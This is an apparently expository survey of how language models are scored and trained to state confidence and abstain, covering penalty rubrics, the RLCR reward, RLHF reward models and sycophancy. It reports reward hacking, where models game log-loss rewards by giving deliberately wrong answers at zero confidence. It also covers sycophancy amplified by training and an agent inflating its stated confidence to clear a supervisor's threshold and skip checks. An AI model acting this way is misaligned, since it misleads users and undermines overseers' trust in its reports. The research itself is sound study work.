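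The column for an unstated penalty of 1 suggests that a penalty is enough to make the check worthwhile, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Stating the rule also allows one model to be the best at every penalty. If the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, a model has to choose one level of caution, which will be too low for some graders and too high for others.

Stating the rule helped the models without the check too. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

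Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so a test with unstated rules is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, although scoring that is hard. Their three grades leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess" and treat all errors as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues also say that the experiment isn't a controlled comparison of the four models, which ran with default settings and different costs.

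### Whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric changes which reply scores best, but a model might not respond to it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose anything from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer and could abstain for 0. The models' behavior changed very little with the penalty. At a penalty of 100, answering is better than abstaining only when confidence is above about 0.99, yet the models still answered nearly everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

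Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-nano's normalised score from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. Abstaining every time would have scored 0, better than either. So the models didn't act on their stated confidence, and that confidence was too high to be a good guide at such large penalties.

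Other results are less bleak. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more when the instructions set a higher confidence threshold. Without an instructed threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6 per cent. If that confidence is accurate, the model behaved as though a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points for every point a right answer gained.

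Moon's experiments, published in November 2026, are the most direct challenge to the idea that stating a rule makes a model behave accordingly. He tested twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 factual questions. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, with or without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

| Stated threshold | Abstentions without the extra line | Abstentions with it |
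|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the size of the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, although the rule calls for them to abstain more. Moon also looked for questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which no fixed belief can justify. This happened on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and on 40 per cent in one version.

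A model should abstain at every threshold in the table if it thinks nearly all its answers are more likely wrong than right. To check whether this was the case, Moon asked the models whether their answers were true and converted their replies into calibrated probabilities. Based on those probabilities, the models should have answered 46 per cent of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. With the extra line, they answered 7 to 9 per cent at all three.

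A program outside the model can compare such a probability with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program's decisions scored higher than the models' own for all twelve versions, but this advantage depended on suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on trivia questions and used them on PopQA, the program scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining.

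He also trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this reversal. But when asked to keep its reply to a few words, the model answered 93 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75, where it had otherwise answered almost none. It seems to have learned to decide when to abstain partly by the form of the prompt.

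The models Moon tested were small, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Still, Moon's results are a good reason not to judge an open rubric by the abstention rate alone. A model can abstain often just because the prompt mentions abstaining, regardless of the stakes.

### How testers score abstention in late 2026

Some developers and testers now subtract points for wrong answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's test results and risks, includes a net score for factual questions that the model answers without looking anything up. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives the formula as correct answers minus incorrect ones. This is a penalty of 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and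 more wrong answers. Its accuracy is therefore higher, but its net score is slightly lower.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) of Artificial Analysis used the same penalty in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions scored from −100 to 100. The company revised the questions in October 2026. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with a net score of 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and its net score implies that it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong. Gemini's published figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Fable would score higher than Gemini if the penalty were less than roughly half a point per error.

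Artificial Analysis also combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, where it scores AA-Omniscience differently. Accuracy counts for 10 per cent of the index. Another 5 per cent depends on the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and get the full 5 points. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 of the 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4.

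This formula has no fixed abstention threshold, because the value of one more answer depends on the rest of the model's results. For a model with Gemini's results, answering another question raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above about 0.58. For a model with Fable's results, even an answer certain to be right would add almost nothing. If Fable replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a right answer, it would gain 0.1 points for accuracy. But its wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, which would lower its score by about as much.

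Most of the index still has no penalty for errors. Four benchmarks, including a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, use pass@1 and together make up 45 per cent of the index. Another, AutomationBench-AA, gives zero to an AI agent that breaks a safety rule while carrying out office tasks. An agent that does nothing also gets zero, so an agent that is unsure whether an action is allowed scores no worse by trying it than by doing nothing.

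## Rewarding an answer together with a stated confidence

Training with a 0/1 reward, which does not depend on a model's stated confidence, tends to push that confidence up. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics with this reward and tested on AIME 2024, a school competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

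No loss can elicit the top-answer probability by itself, so one remedy is to ask the model for a confidence with each answer and reward the two together.

### A reward for the pair

Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². At full confidence these are 1 and −1. At a confidence of 0.35, a right answer earns 0.58 and a wrong one loses 0.12.

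If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence for any answer is its probability of being right. The expected reward is then p², which is largest for the most probable answer, so the best report is the mode and its probability. For the repair this is "1 day, 35 per cent", with an expected reward of 0.1225. Saying "1 day, 90 per cent" would lower the expected reward to −0.18.

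This reward is closely related to the penalties that make abstention worthwhile. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that averaging such penalties over many abstention thresholds gives a reward for confidence. For RLCR, the grader picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and counts the answer only if the stated confidence is above t. A right answer then scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. Averaging over all thresholds and doubling the result gives exactly the RLCR reward. Stating a confidence of 0.35 therefore amounts to answering at every threshold below 0.35 and abstaining at every one above it.

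### Why log loss fails here

Log loss is strictly proper, so it might seem just as suitable as squared error. The reward would be 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The best confidence for any given answer is still p, but the expected reward is now

$$p-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. For "1 day" this is 0.35 − 0.647, or about −0.30. The model can do better by naming a duration it knows to be impossible, such as 20 days, and stating zero confidence. That report is perfectly calibrated, and it earns 0.

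Doubling the squared-error penalty in RLCR causes the same problem. The table gives the expected reward of each answer when the model states its true confidence.

| Answer and confidence | RLCR | With log loss | With doubled squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, 0.35 | **0.1225** | −0.297 | −0.105 |
| 3 days, 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.312 | −0.125 |
| 2 days, 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.300 | −0.12 |
| 10 days, 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.300 | −0.12 |
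| 20 days, 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |

Damani and colleagues derive the condition that rules this out. Suppose a right answer earns λ points and the model loses S(q, c), where S is any strictly proper loss for the confidence. With the best confidence, the expected reward is

$$W(p)=\lambda p-p\,S(p,1)-(1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

When p rises slightly, the best confidence rises with it, but this has no first-order effect on the expected loss because the confidence was already at its optimum. The slope of W is therefore λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. For a more probable answer never to be worth less, the slope can't be negative, so

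$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every } p$$

In other words, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. For squared error the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 for being right is just enough. For log loss it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward for being right is enough.

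Tan and colleagues extend the condition to rewards in which the bonus for being right also depends on the stated confidence. If the reward is proper, higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, so it is enough to compare the two rewards near zero confidence. They also calculate that, with log loss, gaming the reward with a deliberately wrong answer scores better than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has a probability below about 0.648. With doubled squared error, the cut-off is 0.5.

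Log loss becomes safe if the model can't state a confidence too close to zero. Tan and colleagues allowed 101 confidence values, from about 0.005 to 0.995, and multiplied the log loss by about 0.19. The reward for a right answer then just offsets the loss from stating the lowest confidence in it.

Restricting a model to a few confidence values does little harm to calibration in theory. Tan and colleagues prove that the best value to report is always one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability. If the allowed values were 0, 0.5 and 1, the best RLCR report for the repair would be "1 day, 50 per cent". But such a coarse list can weaken the incentive to find the right answer. A model whose best guess had a probability below 0.25 of being right would do best to state zero confidence, and its reward would then be 0 whatever it answered.

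### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two sets of questions. The first had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers gave the model eight paragraphs per question, which included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The second set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence.

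They compared the model trained with RLCR to the base model without further training, a model trained with a 0/1 reward, and that 0/1 model combined with a classifier. The classifier was a second copy of Qwen, trained with log loss to predict whether the 0/1 model's answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. The last two columns are averages over datasets that the models hadn't trained on, six for HotpotQA and five for mathematics.

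| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| 0/1 reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
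| 0/1 reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| 0/1 reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The 0/1 reward reduced calibration error on the questions it trained for, but the HotpotQA model gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Its calibration error fell because its accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. On other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

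A model can also have a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, RLCR gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69 per cent of the time. The 0/1 model did so 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. On mathematics, the classifier did better than RLCR, with 78 per cent against 67, but it requires running a second large model.

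Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the 0/1 model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error was 0.09. They also tried giving half credit for abstaining, but that reward trains a model to show only whether its confidence is above one half, and the error was still 0.31.

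The gains also varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.38 after the 0/1 reward and 0.09 after RLCR, but for Qwen3-8B the errors were 0.36 and 0.23. The average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. On these datasets, the RLCR model's confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1, which is impossible for coherent probabilities.

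Tan and colleagues measured the effect of the 0/1 reward on another model, Gemma 4 E2B, using a similar version of HotpotQA. Before training, its average confidence was 46 percentage points above its accuracy. Training widened the gap to 59 points, although accuracy rose from 30 to 40 per cent. After training with RLCR's reward instead, confidence was 6 points below accuracy.

### Whether models find the loophole

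Damani and colleagues first looked for gaming in a small artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with log loss, it soon gave the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero. When trained with squared error, it made real predictions and was right 34.4 per cent of the time. Log loss did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 per cent, so gaming might have been only a theoretical concern there.

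Tan and colleagues then found it on ordinary datasets. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on their version of HotpotQA, by difficulty, and on medium-difficulty mathematics problems from DeepMath.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| With doubled squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
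| With log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| With limited log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |

With doubled squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. That fits the theory, because giving up earns more reward only when the best answer is unlikely to be right. This failure is also hard to detect, because overall accuracy might even rise if a model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones. Rewarding calibration but not correctness drove accuracy to almost zero on every dataset.

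The theory predicts less well which models will learn to exploit the loophole. It implies that Gemma 4 E2B had a stronger incentive to give up under log loss than under doubled squared error. But the model's accuracy was 42 per cent with log loss and 30 per cent with doubled squared error, compared with 40 per cent with the 0/1 reward. Closing the loophole does not guarantee good training either. One reward that satisfies the condition, but punishes overconfidence much more heavily than RLCR, cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems to 22.6 per cent.

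### Low confidence and hard questions

RLCR gives little extra reward for a right answer when the stated confidence is low. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more points than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 points at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.1 at 0.05 and nothing at a confidence of zero. A model that has learned to state almost no confidence on hard problems therefore has little incentive to get better at them. Raising the reward for correctness from 1 point to 2 would widen the gap to 1 + 2q without changing which stated confidence maximizes the expected reward.

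This may partly explain a result in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). Accuracy under RLCR peaked after about 400 training steps and then fell, while the squared error of the stated confidences kept improving. On one set of mathematics problems, a small model used only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A model with 4 billion parameters didn't have this problem.

Confidence can also collapse when the model has to state it before reasoning. This early estimate would be useful for deciding whether a question is worth a long attempt. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give one confidence before reasoning and another after it. When both were rewarded from the start, the earlier confidence got a weak training signal, settled on a handful of values and never recovered. Training the earlier confidence first kept its values varied enough for the later stage to work.

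### Correcting confidence without knowing the answers

Training with RLCR requires knowing which answers are right. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the same pair, the mode and its probability, and their loss is the RLCR reward with its sign reversed. But they correct an overconfident model by comparing it with a better-calibrated one, so they don't need the right answers.

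Their simplest example involves two forecasters who predict whether investments will double in value. One says 10 per cent for half of the investments and 70 per cent for the other half. The other always says 50 per cent and is known to be calibrated, so half of the investments must double. The first forecaster's numbers average only 40 per cent, so they can't all be right. The smallest correction, measured by squared error, raises them to 20 and 80 per cent. This lowers the expected squared error by 0.01, however the successes are divided between the two groups.

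Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the two sets of reports couldn't both be calibrated. They applied the method to multiple-choice questions, using each model's probability for its chosen option as the confidence. The pretrained version of each model served as the calibrated reference for the version that developers had trained further to follow instructions. These are the calibration errors on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge:

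| Model | Pretrained version | Instruction-trained version | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose very slightly. The method worked less well for Llama, whose pretrained version gave many answers a low confidence and so provided less useful information. The method needs a reference that is at least roughly calibrated, and the amount of computation grows with the number of possible reports, so it may not be practical for open-ended questions.

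### What the pair leaves out

Even a perfect answer-and-confidence pair leaves out much of a model's belief. The pair "1 day, 35 per cent" doesn't show how the other 65 per cent is divided. A model that assigns no probability to the repair taking more than three days could give the same pair, with the same expected reward, as the model that assigns a 20 per cent chance to ten days.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write several different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. With three answers, the best report for the repair lists 1 day at 0.35, 3 days at 0.25 and either 2 or 10 days at 0.20. Listing 2 days earns the same expected reward as listing 10, so even this reward doesn't ensure that the model mentions 10 days. With four answers,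 the report would contain the whole belief.

They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR:

| Dataset | Right answers per set, single → several | First answer right, single → several |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% |

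Some medical and programming questions have more than one right answer. The new model's sets contained more right answers and took fewer than half as many tokens to write. On the medical questions, though, its first answer was right less often, so a user who wanted only one diagnosis would have done better with ordinary RLCR.

The stated probabilities were well calibrated for medical diagnosis, with an error of 0.01 for the first answer. On HotpotQA the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model strongly tended to give three confidences that added up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, although fewer than 30 per cent of the sets contained the right answer. Dropping this pattern would have earned a higher reward, but Puri and colleagues found that the model didn't explore enough alternatives during training to do so.

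If the possible answers form a short, known list, a model can give every option a probability without writing any text. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe such a system for decisions like sending a court document to the right department. They train it directly with log loss and squared error, but also set out how reinforcement learning could reach the same result. The model picks option a with probability p<sub>a</sub> and gets a reward of c<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>a</sub>, where c<sub>a</sub> is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The average direction in which training moves the model is then

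$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla\log p_a=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a (p_a-c_a)^2$$

where ∇ stands for the change with respect to the model's parameters. The right side is half the direction that reduces squared error fastest, so this reward pushes the probabilities towards the true frequencies, whereas a 0/1 reward pushes all of the probability onto the mode. For the repair, the push would stop once the model chose "1 day" 35 per cent of the time and "10 days" 20 per cent of the time. The list of options has to include ten days for this to work, or at least an option for "none of these", which Antunes and colleagues build into their system.

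## Scores that depend on approval or on the report's own effects

The rewards in the previous section require someone to know whether an answer was right. Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for advice about a quarrel with a neighbour, have no known right answer to check against. Developers therefore ask people which of two replies they prefer and train the model on those choices, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model's score then depends on what people approve of, which may differ from what is true or useful.

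### What a fitted reward summarises

Developers usually begin by training a reward model, a network that gives each reply a number R. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b:

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{R(a)}}{e^{R(a)}+e^{R(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

The reward model learns by minimising log loss on the raters' recorded choices. Log loss is strictly proper, so if raters compare only two replies, A and B, the best fit makes the predicted probability of choosing A equal to the share of raters who chose it. If 60 per cent choose A, A's fitted reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

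That share doesn't measure how much the choice matters to each rater. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to the 60 per cent, and B is worth 10 points more than A to the other 40 per cent. On average B is worth 3.4 points more, but the fitted reward favours A by ln 1.5. The fitted reward would be the same if the minority preferred B by only a hundredth of a point, in which case A would be better on average.

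Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what happens with any number of replies. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any reply any number. The fitted reward then ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of wins against the others. The reason is that, at the best fit, each reply's predicted wins match its actual wins:

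$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}=\sum_b P_{\text{actual}}(a\succ b)$$

All replies face the same field, so a higher reward means more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. (The proof also adds a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures that a best fit exists and doesn't change the ranking.)

Borda count can disagree with the majority as well as with the mean. Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C, 5 per cent rank them A, C, B, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. Then 55 per cent prefer A to each of the other replies, and 95 per cent prefer B to C. The average share of wins is 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B, so B gets the highest reward, although most raters like A best. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The largest group of raters could also have put A first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 0.45.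 Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can have this kind of incentive to misreport.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Reading about it takes them a moment, while a poorer student may need the information to afford college. Training on users' choices would teach the chatbot to leave the grant out.

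The fitted reward gives the same order as the mean if raters differ only through random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that otherwise no method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone. As the example of A and B shows, two populations whose means are in opposite orders can make identical choices. Fitting numerical ratings by squared error would give the mean if raters could state their benefits on a common scale. Whether the mean is a better target is a matter of judgement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

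A small simulation confirmed the theorem. Each option has a base value between 0 and 1. Options with a base value below 0.8 are worth that amount to everyone. Options with a base value above 0.8 are worth either nothing or twice their base value, with equal probability, so their mean is still the base value. An option worth 0.7 to everyone wins 80 per cent of comparisons, while an option worth either 0 or 1.8 wins only 50 per cent, despite its higher mean of 0.9. The learned rewards closely followed the share of wins.

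A second experiment used real comparisons of chatbot replies. In half of them, raters had chosen the more helpful reply, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the reward model's training data didn't include which instruction applied. The researchers then tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the model gave the harmful reply a higher reward than the safe one.

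| Training data and method | Jailbreak rate | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one reward per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of rewards, judged by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution of rewards, judged by its 1 per cent quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last two rows, the model gives each reply a probability distribution over rewards, which can be wide when raters would judge the reply differently under different instructions. Scoring each reply by a low quantile of its distribution penalises replies that do badly under either instruction. This roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard method, but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats such cases as part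 of a wider pattern in which a training loss acts as a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose.

### How training magnifies a small difference

After fitting the reward model, developers train the language model to write replies with high rewards. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

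Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of reply y, π(y) is the new probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}$$

This follows from rewriting the objective as β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

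Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of reply A over reply B by e^(d/β), where d is A's reward minus B's. If d is ln 1.5, this factor is 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Probability of A, starting from 50% | Probability of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give each reply, then at β = 1 it learns to give each one as often as raters chose it. At β = 0.1, a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the model's replies. As β approaches zero, the model comes to give only the reply with the highest reward, much as training with a 0/1 reward pushes a model to the mode.

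The penalty restrains the model less if developers repeat the training and start each round from the previous round's model. Ten rounds with β = 1 and the same rewards multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, which has the same effect as one round with β = 0.1.

### When most raters are wrong

The same calculation applies to questions of fact. Return to the manual that misprints a three-day repair as one day, and suppose that 70 per cent of raters believe the manual and choose the answer "1 day". The fitted reward favours that answer by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A starting model that had worked out the truth and answered "3 days" 90 per cent of the time would, with β = 0.1, end up answering "1 day" 99.8 per cent of the time. Nothing in this calculation requires the model's belief about the repair to change. (Under "When the best-scoring report is an honest one", a theorem considers whether such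 a model may learn to simulate its evaluator.)

Checking whether raters agree wouldn't help, because the raters who know the right answer are the ones who disagree with the majority. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about biases from shared working conditions. If those conditions push many raters in the same direction, quality checks based on agreement won't remove the bias.

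Raters can also reward an error they don't share, if they prefer replies that agree with the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such replies sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the penalised optimum to work out when training makes it worse. They find that, for a user who has stated a false belief, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(R/β) is larger over the starting model's agreeing replies than over its correcting replies.

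With weak optimisation (a large β), this amounts to comparing the average rewards. With strong optimisation, the result depends more on the highest-reward replies of each kind. Suppose every correcting reply has a reward of 1, while 90 per cent of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and 10 per cent have a reward of 2. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or correct, training with β = 1 reduces agreement to 38 per cent. Training with β = 0.1 raises it to 99.95 per cent, although agreeing replies have an average reward of only 0.2. A reward model that usually scores corrections higher can therefore still make a model more sycophantic.

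To measure how often existing reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, so the models did not show a general preference for falsehood. The researchers then sampled several replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made the chosen replies more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others.

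Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt, it subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing reply. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against an imperfect one might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because that person is likely to share the mistake in the prompt. If so, independent raters would reduce the problem, except when the mistake is a popular misprint that they are likely to believe too.

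### Do people approve of sycophancy?

Several recent experiments suggest that users prefer sycophantic replies, at least in conversations about personal matters and opinions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than other replies, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A reward model trained on these choices would favour replies that make users feel understood, even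 if the developer wanted good advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the default. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the default version 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it for feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had given the feedback.

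However, participants didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. Ratings like these would discourage a developer from making the model more objective, but they wouldn't clearly encourage making it more flattering. The participants also weren't asking the factual questions on which the objective version was more accurate, and they might value accuracy more when an error would harm them.

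### Approval of a stated confidence

Approval can distort a stated probability even when the grader also checks it against the outcome. Suppose a model states a confidence r in an answer that has probability p of being right. It gets the usual Brier reward, −(r − c)², where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Raters also like confident answers, which adds w times r. The expected reward is

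$$-(r-p)^2-p(1-p)+wr$$

Its slope in r is −2(r − p) + w, so the best report is p + w/2, capped at 1. With w = 0.2, a model that gives "1 day" a probability of 0.35 should report 0.45.

A grader who knows w can undo this distortion by subtracting 0.1, unless the report has reached 1. An approval threshold causes a worse distortion. Suppose an AI agent gets a bonus whenever its stated confidence is at least 0.7, because a supervisor then lets it act without further checks. The agent gains by exaggerating if the bonus is larger than (0.7 − p)², the score it expects to lose by claiming 0.7 instead of p. With a bonus of 0.16, every agent with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 does best by claiming exactly 0.7.

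| True probability | Best report, Brier reward only | With 0.2 times confidence added | With a bonus of 0.16 at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In the last column, the supervisor can't distinguish a probability of 0.35 from one of 0.60.

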